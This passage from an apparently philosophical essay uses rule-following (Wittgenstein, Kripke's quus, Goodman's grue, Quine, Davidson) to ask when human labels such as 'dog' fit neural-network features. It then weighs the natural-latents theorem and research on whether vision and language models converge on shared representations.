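It is easy to construct rules that agree so far and then diverge. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, give the series 2, 4, 8. If the rule is doubling, the next number is 16. If the rule is to add 2 and 4 by turns, it is 10. A third rule is the formula

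f(n) = 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988

which gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and then 7004. A fourth term would exclude at least two of these rules, but infinitely many formulas fit any finite series and disagree about what comes next.

Wittgenstein lets us say that the teacher meant 1002 to follow 1000, but he asks what this amounts to. The teacher didn't think of that step when giving the order, let alone the step from 100,034 to 100,036. If he explains that he wanted the next number but one after every number, the pupil has another sentence to apply, and may think it requires 1004 after 1000. Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

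Wittgenstein turns this into a paradox in remark 201. If every action fits a rule under some reading, it also breaks the rule under another, so the rule excludes nothing. He blames the assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. At some point people run out of reasons, like the person in remark 217 who says "This is simply what I do," and act as their training has led them to.

Training of this kind works only between people who react alike. In remark 208, a teacher teaches a pupil the word "same" by showing him the same colours and shapes, having him continue patterns, and responding with agreement, rejection or encouragement. The teacher has no deeper understanding that the examples fail to convey. But the pupil has to notice roughly what the teacher notices in the examples, and has to take a frown as a correction.

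In remark 242, Wittgenstein adds that people who communicate have to agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions. Measurement also depends on such agreement, since nobody would say two carpenters were measuring if they kept getting different lengths for the same plank with the same ruler. Wittgenstein answers the objection that this lets human agreement decide what is true by saying that people agree in the language they use, not in their opinions. He calls this agreement in "form of life". Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, warns against making too much of that phrase, which occurs only three times in the *Investigations*. The argument rests on the plainer point that people who share a word apply it alike in most cases.

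Wittgenstein also considers an explorer who reaches a country with an unknown language and wants to know when people there are giving orders, obeying them or rebelling. He writes that "the common behaviour of mankind" is the "system of reference" for interpreting what they say (remark 206). He then imagines people who go about ordinary activities while making speech-like sounds that have no regular connection with their actions. The sounds matter, since gagging one of these people throws his actions into confusion, but Wittgenstein hesitates to call them a language because there is too little regularity in them.

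### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the argument its most quoted form. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic, whom Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, calls "bizarre" after Kripke, asks how she knows that the answer isn't 5. Perhaps the plus sign, as she used it until today, stood for a different function, which Kripke named "quus":

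x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but doubts that any fact about her made "plus" mean addition. She may reply that she is applying the same rule as before. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes the book's response to this: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples". Kripke lets her search her whole history and everything in her mind for the missing fact, and argues that she won't find it.

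Kripke's solution, which he also attributes to Wittgenstein, stops looking for a fact inside the individual that settles what she means. Other people are entitled to say that a speaker means addition as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they withdraw the description if she starts answering 5. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) summarise this as the view that an extension of a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction.

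Many scholars deny that Wittgenstein held this. Kripke himself called it Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). Critics such as John McDowell, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker complain that Kripke stops at the paradox in remark 201 and passes over the next paragraph, where Wittgenstein says it rests on a misunderstanding. The book-length survey *Kripke's Wittgenstein* (2026) covers objections from more than twenty philosophers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes every reading of the related argument about private languages as controversial. This dispute has limited bearing on labels, because on either reading a list of examples doesn't determine how to apply a label to new cases, and people agree on new cases because of something they share besides the list.

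### Which things are alike

Nelson Goodman had already raised a similar problem about things instead of numbers in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t is green. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Those emeralds are then all both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after t will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

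Goodman answered the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a time by arguing that this depends on which words one starts with. The word "bleen" applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, and would object that the definition of "green" mentions a time. Goodman instead favored "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have based many past predictions on it and none on "grue".

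*Qualities, Universals, Kinds* accepts that telling good inductions from bad ones is an important problem, but argues that the grue example misstates it because of logical ambiguities. The case for shared reactions doesn't depend on that example, because it requires only that a set of examples belongs to many classes and that people pick one without having excluded the others.

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine asked how people extend a word to new cases. Two green emeralds seem more alike to us than a green one and a blue one, regardless of when they are examined. A child who learns "yellow" from a few yellow things has to apply it to others that are similar in the right respect, and no definition tells her which respect that is. So she needs some sense of likeness before she learns any words. Quine wrote that "a standard of similarity is in some sense innate" (quoted in the encyclopedia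 article *Natural kind*). He thought natural selection had made this standard fairly reliable, because animals that generalised badly tended to die young.

Quine thought people could move beyond their inborn sense of similarity. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, yet zoologists group it with the kangaroo. Science replaces one standard of similarity with another, so two people with the same inborn sense of similarity may sort animals differently once one of them has studied zoology.

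John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, concluded in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that successful AI has to solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and that this problem seemed to be one to evade. Engineers who build neural networks do evade it, by letting training produce a standard of similarity instead of writing one down. Interpretability researchers face the problem again when they ask whether that standard is close to their own.

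### A triangle of reactions

Quine's account explains how one person generalises. Donald Davidson, in "The Second Person" (1992), used similarity to explain how one creature can tell what another is talking about. He starts from a child who learns to say "table" when a table is in view. The table reflects light, which stimulates the child's eyes and sends signals along nerves. If anything, there is more reason to say that the child is responding to the stimulation of the eyes than to the table, even though the table seems the natural answer. The right stimulation always produces the word, whereas a table doesn't produce it in the dark.

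Davidson answers that calling the child's response a response to tables is natural because it is natural to us. The child finds tables similar. So does an adult, who also finds the child's sounds similar, hearing each one as "table". A line from the child towards the causes of the child's response and a line from the adult towards the causes of the adult's response meet at the table. Both are responding to the table, so it makes sense to say that the child's word is about tables. Davidson calls this triangulation. It works only if the two of them naturally group things in much the same way, so a speaker needs "others enough like oneself".

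On Davidson's account, triangulation is necessary but not sufficient for having a concept. He points out that mice are very good at telling cats from trees and lions, but having the concept of a cat also requires understanding that one could mistake something else for a cat. Kripke requires a speaker to do what others do, whereas Davidson allows two people to mean different things by the same words, provided that each can interpret the other.

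Some dispute Davidson's further claim that nobody could have thoughts without ever having interacted with another person. Montminy examines it by considering a Robinson Crusoe who has always lived alone. According to Davidson, this Crusoe has no thoughts about anything, because there is no fact about what he is responding to. The blog essay *Triangulation* (2021) argues that if Crusoe's sense of what is similar can't settle whether he is thinking about tables or about patterns of light, it is hard to see how adding a second person with the same sort of sense could.

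In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig distinguishes two uses Davidson makes of triangulation. One is to explain how anyone acquires the idea of objective truth, and the other is to identify which of many causes a thought is about. Labelling a feature involves only identifying the cause, and the person who does the labelling is always there as a second party. The argument about labels therefore doesn't depend on whether triangulation explains the idea of objective truth. It needs only the modest claim that someone who interprets another system relies on both of them finding the same things similar.

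### From the child to the feature

The dog feature can be treated like the child. It has fired on photographs of spaniels, on a sentence about a puppy and on the word *Hund*. A researcher finds these cases alike and labels the feature "dog". "Pet" and "dog-like animal" also fit the record, and a few more examples would decide between these labels. Other rivals are built like "grue". Let "dox" apply to dogs in the passages that researchers have read so far and to foxes in all other passages. The next batch of passages will probably refute "dox", but it can't refute a version that switches to foxes after that batch. Explainer models never propose such labels, and nobody thinks they should. The recorded firings can't explain why, because they fit "dox" as well as they fit "dog".

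The researcher also has to find the responses alike, as the adult does with the child's sounds. Researchers make this judgement when they choose a direction to measure along, or design a method that produces one. Each firing then counts as the same response because it is a high reading along that direction. An SAE trained on different text might have features for "red" and "blue" where this one has a feature for "purple", and so group the responses differently.

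Locating the cause of a feature's firing also matters in practice. The automatic label for the Llama feature, "references to coffee", placed the cause in the world, as a human reader would have, but the cause was the spelling *coff*. Tests across languages and pictures are a good safeguard against this mistake, because *Hund* and a photograph of a spaniel share neither letters nor pixels. Even if a feature passes these tests, a long list of particular words and image patterns would also fit its firings. Researchers prefer "dog" to the list because they see dogs in all of those inputs.

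Wittgenstein's example of the gagged speakers suggests a limit on what steering can show. When researchers switch a feature off and the model's output becomes confused, they learn that the feature matters. But if they can find no regularity in when it fires, they still have no reason to give it one name rather than another.

A researcher who labels a feature "dog" therefore presupposes at least four things. The list is inferred from the work of Wittgenstein, Quine and Davidson, none of whom wrote one for machines.

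1. The model groups the known cases as people do. The feature fires on the examples that people call dogs and stays low on those they don't.
2. The model continues to new cases as people would. Shown a breed that appeared in none of the examples, the feature fires.
3. The model treats the same things as relevant and the same things as mistakes. It puts a terrier with a Great Dane because of the kind of animal they are, and not because both wear collars. If the feature fires on a wolf, something in the model's later processing or its training counts against that.
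4. People agree among themselves about the concept. Those who read the label would sort the cases much as the person who wrote it did.

A label is correct only if the model groups both known and new cases largely as people do. The label "dog" covers dogs that nobody has shown the model, so matching people on past examples is not enough. The match need not be perfect, since people sometimes mistake wolves for dogs and still have the concept, and Davidson's adult could interpret a child who made occasional mistakes. If mismatches were usual, the researcher would have no grounds for calling them mistakes about dogs and should look for another label.

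Whether a correct label also requires shared standards of relevance and error depends on how much the researcher is claiming. "This feature fires on dogs" can be true even if the feature responds to collars, as long as dogs and collars occur together in all the cases the claim covers. "The model has the concept of a dog" is a stronger claim, because a concept can be misapplied. It is true only if something makes it a mistake for the model to classify a wolf as a dog.

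Agreement among people mainly affects whether a label is useful. A researcher may define "deception" as intentionally causing a false belief and correctly apply the label to a feature that matches this definition. If many readers take the word to cover any falsehood, the label will still mislead them. Wittgenstein would add that some group of people must apply the words in the definition alike, so the label still requires some agreement. That agreement can be weak even when people feel confident, as Colin and colleagues found with image features.

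A label can also be useful without being correct. Someone who wants to find the dogs in a collection of holiday photographs can rely on a feature that fails on wolves. The feature only has to pick out the same photographs in that collection as people would. Safety monitoring requires much more of a label, because developers rely on it in situations that differ from the ones they tested.

### Does access to the mechanism answer the sceptic?

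Kripke's sceptical argument concerns a person doing addition, and nobody can read the rule for addition in a person's brain. A model's developers, however, have full access to its weights, so they can calculate how strongly a feature would fire on any passage that fits into the model's context window. The number of such passages is astronomically large but finite, whereas addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. So there is a fact about what the feature would do in every case, including those that no one has tested.

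This is a fact about dispositions, and Kripke objected to explaining meaning by dispositions. He argued that a person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. That objection has little force against a feature with a finite set of possible inputs. His objection about errors still applies, because a person's dispositions determine only what she will answer, not what she ought to answer if she means addition. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong sums. If her dispositions settle which function she means, those sums are correct answers to some other function, and she never makes a mistake.

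The same applies to the dog feature. Suppose researchers calculate every reading and find that the feature fires on all dogs and on about one wolf in ten. Even with the complete set of readings, they could conclude either that the feature represents dogs and sometimes errs, or that it accurately represents a class made up of dogs and certain wolves.

Kripke considered the reply that a machine which gives a wrong sum is malfunctioning. Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* that this reply fails because whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, which is what the sceptic is asking. In any real machine, gears stick and parts melt, so saying that it runs the program for addition already involves deciding which of its movements to ignore. Wittgenstein had similarly observed in remark 193 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that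 people speak as if a machine's future movements were already in it. They forget that its parts might bend or break because they are using the machine as a symbol of a way of moving.

Barman and colleagues describe a current example, in which models trained on additions up to a certain number of digits were nearly perfect within that range, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six kinds of remedy from the literature raised the limit, in some cases by a lot, but accuracy still collapsed past the new limit. One could describe such a model as adding but failing on long numbers, or as correctly computing a function that matches addition only for short ones. Barman and colleagues favour something like the second description, because the rule for addition doesn't change with the number of digits. But a tired person who loses her place in a forty-digit sum is still adding, and we say so partly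 because she would accept the correction.

Kripke allowed that the designer's intentions settle what counts as a malfunction in an ordinary calculator. A trained language model is a harder case, because no engineer decided what most of its features were for.

Some philosophers think Kripke's argument fails even for machines. Stabler's *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) defends the usual definition of physical computation, arguing that it escapes Kripke's objections without becoming circular. Jerry Fodor defended idealisation in general. Physicists use the ideal gas law although no real gas obeys it exactly, and nobody objects that they must first have decided which gases are defective. In the same way, one might say that a calculator would add correctly if its parts never wore out and its memory never filled up.

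Interpretability makes a reply of this sort more concrete. A machine that computes quus needs some part that checks whether a number has reached 57. If researchers trace the whole mechanism and find a part that carries digits but no such check, they have good reason to predict 125, and to prefer "addition" to "quus". Kripke's sceptic can correctly answer that predicting what the machine will do doesn't set a standard for what it should do, but a researcher extending a label to new cases mostly wants the prediction. Mechanistic evidence can therefore support the second presupposition on the list, continuing as people would, much better than a list of firings can, though it doesn't by itself show which firings are errors.

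Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe two possible sources for a standard of error. Some philosophers hold that such a standard exists if other parties can assess a state as right or wrong, and people do assess models in training and in use. Others hold that a state can be wrong once it has the function of representing something, as a heart can fail because it has the function of pumping blood. Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière, who argue that training gives internal states such functions because it keeps the states that help the model succeed. If training kept a direction because its firing on dogs improved predictions, its firing on a wolf is an error, whether or not anyone notices.

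This supplies part of the missing fact, but only where the training history distinguishes between the two labels. If the training text contained many passages where confusing wolves with dogs led to bad predictions, the history favours "dog" over "dog-like animal". If wolves hardly ever came up, or if treating them as dogs did not make predictions worse, the history fits both labels, and the sceptic can ask again what training selected for. A standard based on people's own assessment avoids this gap. But then the feature's activation on a wolf counts as an error because people judge it to be one, and their judgements depend on the shared reactions with which the argument began.

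### Our reactions or only their traces

Even if people set the standard for applying a label, the model has to sort cases, including new ones, as they do. A child learns to do this partly because she is born with a sense of likeness similar to other people's and reacts to their smiles and frowns. A language model has neither that sense nor those reactions, but it was trained on more human text than any person could read. Barman and colleagues, Beckmann and Queloz, and others disagree about how far this training enables it to sort as people do.

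Beckmann and Queloz argue that training on text leads models to concepts much like ours. Writers may call the Golden Gate Bridge a San Francisco landmark or an Art Deco marvel, or mention its unusual orange color, and a model predicts text better if it treats these as references to the same thing. Beckmann and Queloz require a feature for the bridge to be sensitive, activating when the bridge comes up, and specific, activating most strongly only then. A feature that is sensitive but not specific might represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet met both requirements. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its own physical form by claiming to be the bridge.

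In 2025, Tarng and colleagues found a feature that bears directly on how a model extends a concept to new cases. It fires on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in a typed smiley, and on code that draws eyes. Someone who had learned "eye" from faces would very likely extend the word in the same way. But people have written about smileys, so the model may be repeating extensions that people had already made rather than making its own.

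Text is a trace in the sense that it records what people found similar, but not the reactions that made them find it so. A system can learn from this record to group things as people do and still group new cases differently, as the pupil did after 1000. The *coff* feature suggests how this might happen. A model processes text as pieces of words, so similar spelling can influence how it groups words in a way that it seldom influences someone reading for meaning.

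Davidson imagined an observer who thinks that a heat-seeking missile wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer has no better explanation, but he is wrong, since the missile moves as it does only because people with that desire built it. Similarly, one could say that a model's dog feature sorts things as we do because people who find dogs alike wrote the training text. The comparison is imperfect because Davidson denied that the missile had beliefs on the grounds that it lacked a thinking creature's rich range of behaviour, and language models have a rich range at least in conversation. He also declined to decide whether computers' origin is all that prevents them from being rational.

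A teacher also corrects a pupil, and models get some correction too. During pretraining, each poor prediction leads to a small change in the weights. Later, human raters or models trained on their preferences mark answers as better or worse. This is closer to the agreement and rejection of remark 208 than the word "trace" suggests. But Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker remains answerable to other people, who can object to a use nobody foresaw, while a trained model under test faces only a benchmark, which they call a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases. They therefore recommend testing whether a model can state a general rule and apply it to new values, instead of only counting right answers.

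Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes the sceptical side much further. He argues that only people decide what counts as correct and are accountable, and that a model's output has whatever standing people give it. He thinks more capable models don't change this, because being bound by a norm is a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, not an ability that a test could detect. He cites the rule-following argument as proof that no fact about an isolated system settles its standing. He doesn't think experiments in which models partly succeed in reporting their internal states count against this, because they show causes and effects, not commitments. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

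If Fenoglio is right, no model has concepts in the full sense, so "the model has the concept of a dog" is false of every model. His argument doesn't affect labels that imply less. A thermometer takes no part in the practice of measuring temperature, yet people can judge its reading right or wrong by their own standard. Similarly, "dog" can be the right label for a feature that fires on dogs and continues to do so, regardless of whose standard it is. Fenoglio's argument can't show whether a feature will continue to fire on dogs, because he designed his criterion to be independent of what a system does.

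The difference between sharing people's reactions and learning from the traces those reactions leave in text matters wherever the text gives little guidance. People have described dogs in so many postures and languages that a model trained on these descriptions will rarely encounter a dog that none of them prepares it for. People have written much less about language models that mislead their users, and they disagree about whether to call this "deception". A researcher who gives a feature that label therefore relies more heavily on the model extending the concept to new cases as people would, and on people agreeing about how to extend it.

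## The view that people and models arrive at the same concepts

On the account drawn from Wittgenstein, Quine and Davidson, people continue from examples in the same way because they share untaught reactions, which a language model lacks. Some AI researchers think a model can do without these reactions, because any system that has to predict the world does better if it picks up the world's regularities. A pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 when adding 2s will miscount sheep, and a network that groups terriers with foxes will make bad predictions about terriers. If this pressure is strong enough, people and models will end up with similar concepts however differently they started, and human labels will mostly fit the model's features.

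### The same features in different networks

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks form analogous features and connect them in analogous ways, which they called universality. Their best examples were detectors for edges and curves, which they found in several image networks, though they described the evidence as anecdotal.

Stronger evidence comes from combining networks. In a 2015 experiment reviewed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), Lenc and Vedaldi joined the front layers of one image network to the back layers of another, with a small trained layer in between. The combined network performed well even though one of the original networks was trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues found individual neurons, which they named "Rosetta neurons", that respond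 to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

Lenc and Vedaldi also found that early layers are easier to exchange than later ones. Early layers respond to things like edges, and there may be few efficient ways to detect an edge. A concept like "dog" depends on later layers, where networks differ more. Researchers are also more likely to notice and report a feature they recognise than a neuron that fires on both cats and cars. The evidence for universality is therefore strongest for simple visual features, whose labels people rarely dispute.

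### Natural latents

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He thinks that distant parts of the world affect one another mostly through a small amount of summary information, that many kinds of mind will learn these summaries, and that everyday words tend to name them. Temperature is his standard example. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but the temperature in one corner of the container is enough to predict what a thermometer will read in another.

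Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem in *Natural Latents* that supports part of this hypothesis. They start from a problem they credit to Quine, that two models of the world can make identical predictions but have completely different internal structures. They ask when it is still possible to translate between two such models.

Suppose that Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might see there. Each explains the observations with a latent, a quantity they infer rather than observe. Bob's latent, Λ, "mediates" between the parts if, for anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

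P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice's latent, Λ′, is "redundant" if either part alone is enough to work it out:

H(Λ′ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ′ | X₂) = 0

Here H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A natural latent is a latent that both mediates and is redundant.

The theorem states that Bob's mediating latent determines Alice's redundant one:

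H(Λ′ | Λ) = 0

To see why, suppose that Alice's latent could still take either of two values once Bob's was known. Alice's latent is redundant, so X₁ alone would show which value was right. That would also give new information about X₂, which must yield the same value. But Bob's latent mediates, so once it is known, X₁ gives no new information about X₂. Bob's latent must therefore determine Alice's.

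Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. If mediation holds to within an error of ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂ bits, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias, the probability that it lands heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 before any flips. The first 1,000 flips are X₁ and the next 1,000 are X₂. Bob thinks in terms of the bias. Alice has no notion of probability and only asks which side came up more often in the first 1,000 flips.

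Bob's latent mediates exactly, because once the bias is known, the first batch gives no further information about the second. Alice's latent is nearly redundant. If the bias is 0.7, both batches will almost certainly contain more heads than tails. If it is 0.51, each batch has about a one in four chance of containing more tails, so the second batch does not reliably predict the first. Such coins are rare, and the average uncertainty is only 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that, given the bias, at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty remain about Alice's answer, so someone who knew only the bias could nearly always predict it.

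The translation works in only one direction, because knowing only that a coin lands "mostly heads" isn't enough to determine whether its bias is 0.7 or 0.9. But if both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice can't get this guarantee without redundancy. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing from seeing it again. He can also use X₂. For Alice's latent to follow from whatever Bob chooses, it has to follow from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

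Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose each part is a single flip instead of 1,000. The flips are still related, because heads on the first raises the probability of heads on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. But neither flip determines anything about the other, so nothing informative is redundant, and no exact natural latent connects them.

Where natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use them. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates, which suits a predictor with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that is redundant, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. They offer this reasoning as an intuition, not as part of the proof.

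### What the theorem assumes

We can apply the theorem to a label by treating Alice as a person who has the concept of a dog and Bob as a model that processes photographs. The theorem's guarantee then depends on four assumptions.

1. The person and the model make the same predictions about the observations in question.
2. They divide those observations into the same parts, such as the left and right halves of a photograph.
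3. Something inside the model accounts for every connection between the parts.
4. The person can apply the concept on the basis of either part alone.

"Dog" fits fairly well, because if one half of the photograph shows a head and the other a tail, either is usually enough to recognise a dog. Only the model's latent has to mediate, that is, account for all the connections between the halves, such as matching fur. If it does, it contains enough information to determine whether the animal is a dog.

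The theorem guarantees less than a researcher needs for a label. It shows that some function maps the model's latent to "dog", but that function may be very complicated and draw on thousands of numbers, in which case no single direction should be labelled "dog". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to find out which words go with which latents. The guarantee also applies only on average. In the coin example, nearly all of the 0.12 bits comes from coins that are almost fair, and for those coins Bob's number is little help in predicting Alice's answer. A label could likewise be reliable for ordinary dogs but not for wolf hybrids.

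Wentworth and Lorell's worked examples are about gases, coins and dice, but many human concepts fit their conditions less neatly. For example, whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker intended. In a long conversation, the only sign of that intention may be one remark near the beginning. The rest of the conversation then doesn't reveal the deception, so the redundancy condition fails.

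Moral concepts raise a further difficulty, because agreement on observations doesn't bring agreement on the concept. Two people can agree about everything that happens on a farm, and about what everyone will say about it, yet disagree about whether it is cruel. A model could learn what people *call* cruel. In the case of torture, this might come close to a natural latent, because almost any sample of speakers would give the same verdict, but for factory farming the verdict would vary from sample to sample. And if people can be wrong about cruelty, as most of them think earlier generations were, then even a perfect record of what they call cruel would not be the concept they are trying to apply.

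### Measuring whether models converge

Huh and colleagues test convergence by comparing whole models. Their "Platonic representation hypothesis" is that networks with different training data and objectives are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world; the shadows correspond to the pictures and sentences that networks are trained on.

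"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks to converge on the same representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general training narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best of those that remain. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which makes a large network less likely to develop a needlessly complicated scheme of its own.

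For an idealised world, they support the hypothesis with a proof. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If dogs appear in 1% of scenes, leads in 1%, and both together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. Huh and colleagues show that, with enough data, certain learning methods arrange items so that the similarity of any two equals their PMI plus a constant. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a vision model and a language model trained with these methods learn the same similarities.

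Real captions leave things out. Huh and colleagues ask whether words can convey a total solar eclipse, or whether a picture can convey the belief in freedom of speech. They accept that the proof strictly holds only when neither words nor pictures lose information.

To measure convergence in real models, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model places nearest to it. They did the same for its caption in a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched:

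overlap = average of (shared neighbours ÷ 10)

Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. That is 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size can inflate similarity scores. On some measures, activations with more numbers look more alike even if they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers across two models and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck. A model with 24 layers and one with 32, for example, allow 768 comparisons.

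The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they belong to the wrong pictures, repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score is below τ. If τ were 0.02, a score of 0.16 would become 0.14.

Calibration greatly changed the results of measures that compare all the similarities among the items at once. With linear CKA, the best known of these, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

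Two later papers reach different conclusions about how much agreement this leaves. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The researchers connected all 1,024 items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that two models had in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. This increase with size flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match. These results suggest that models converge on which items belong together, but much less on the exact distances between them.

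Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, instead question the size of the test. With only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree because the collection contains no closer matches. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's and a language model's nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap fell much less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. In one illustration, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

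The overlap stayed stable when the team let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, to 1% of all items. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. Longer captions helped, but only up to a length between 100 and 250 words. This criticism also affects You and colleagues' main result, which rests on the same 1,024 items. This research supports a label like "car" more than a label for a particular kind of car.

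### From other models to people

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they agree with people. Two models may agree because they learned from the same websites or have the same design. They may also make the same mistakes, which raises their similarity scores. For example, both may react to a horse in poor light as they do to dogs. Landau and Keren (*The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026) point out that such scores can't show whether this reaction is an error. The same problem arose with wolves and the dog feature.

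Extending the claim from models to people requires the further premise that human brains share the representation on which models converge. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states this premise explicitly and treats it as testable. If it is true, whatever brings models closer to one another should also bring them closer to brains. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks resemble brain activity and human judgements of visual similarity, though these comparisons need to be weighed separately from agreement among models.

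Language offers a more direct route to shared concepts. Beckmann and Queloz argue that training on text leads models to concepts much like ours. If they are right, this would happen even if the world itself favoured no particular way of sorting things, because the text already records how people sort them.

Colour words provide some evidence that people and models arrive at the same concepts. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that language models trained only on text represent colour terms at distances that closely match the differences people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues reproduced this result and obtained roughly the same layout by counting which colours occur together in photographs. The two results support different explanations, since the photograph result suggests that the arrangement is present in the visible world, while the text result shows that a model can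 learn it from speakers who have seen that world.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a case that separates the two explanations. In English text, "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster", and in Portuguese text *dragão* has nearly the same position among the matching words. Dragons don't exist, so they can't explain the agreement. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure, but argue that it need not be the fundamental structure of reality and may exist because all the data come from people living under similar conditions on Earth.

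Such agreement would help people who label features. The label "dragon" requires only that the model group dragon stories as people do, whether it learned to do so from reality or from human culture. But if it learned this from culture, there would be less reason to expect human labels to fit a model trained mainly on something other than human language.

### Does interpretability presuppose agreement?

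Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the field is already committed to a claim of this kind, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms that let a network generalise to new cases. Researchers who trace a network's mechanisms hope to find an explanation that someone can grasp, and better tools would not produce one if the algorithms were beyond human understanding.

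Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a reason to take the principle seriously. A network can handle new cases only because its training data contain regularities, and regularities let us describe a large amount of data briefly. Good explanations are brief descriptions too. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that brevity isn't enough, since a compressed file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

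According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), most recent techniques for aligning models or extracting concepts implicitly assume that all observations come from one underlying set of variables and that training recovers those variables.

None of this is evidence that people and models have the same concepts. Searching for a cure presupposes that one exists, but the search can still fail. Interpretability could also succeed for some parts of a network and not for others. And the principle is weaker than the view it seems to support, because people may be able to learn concepts they don't yet have, as physics students do with entropy. Explanatory optimism requires that people could learn what a feature represents, whereas an accurate everyday label requires that they already have a word for it.

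### Do concepts depend on purposes?

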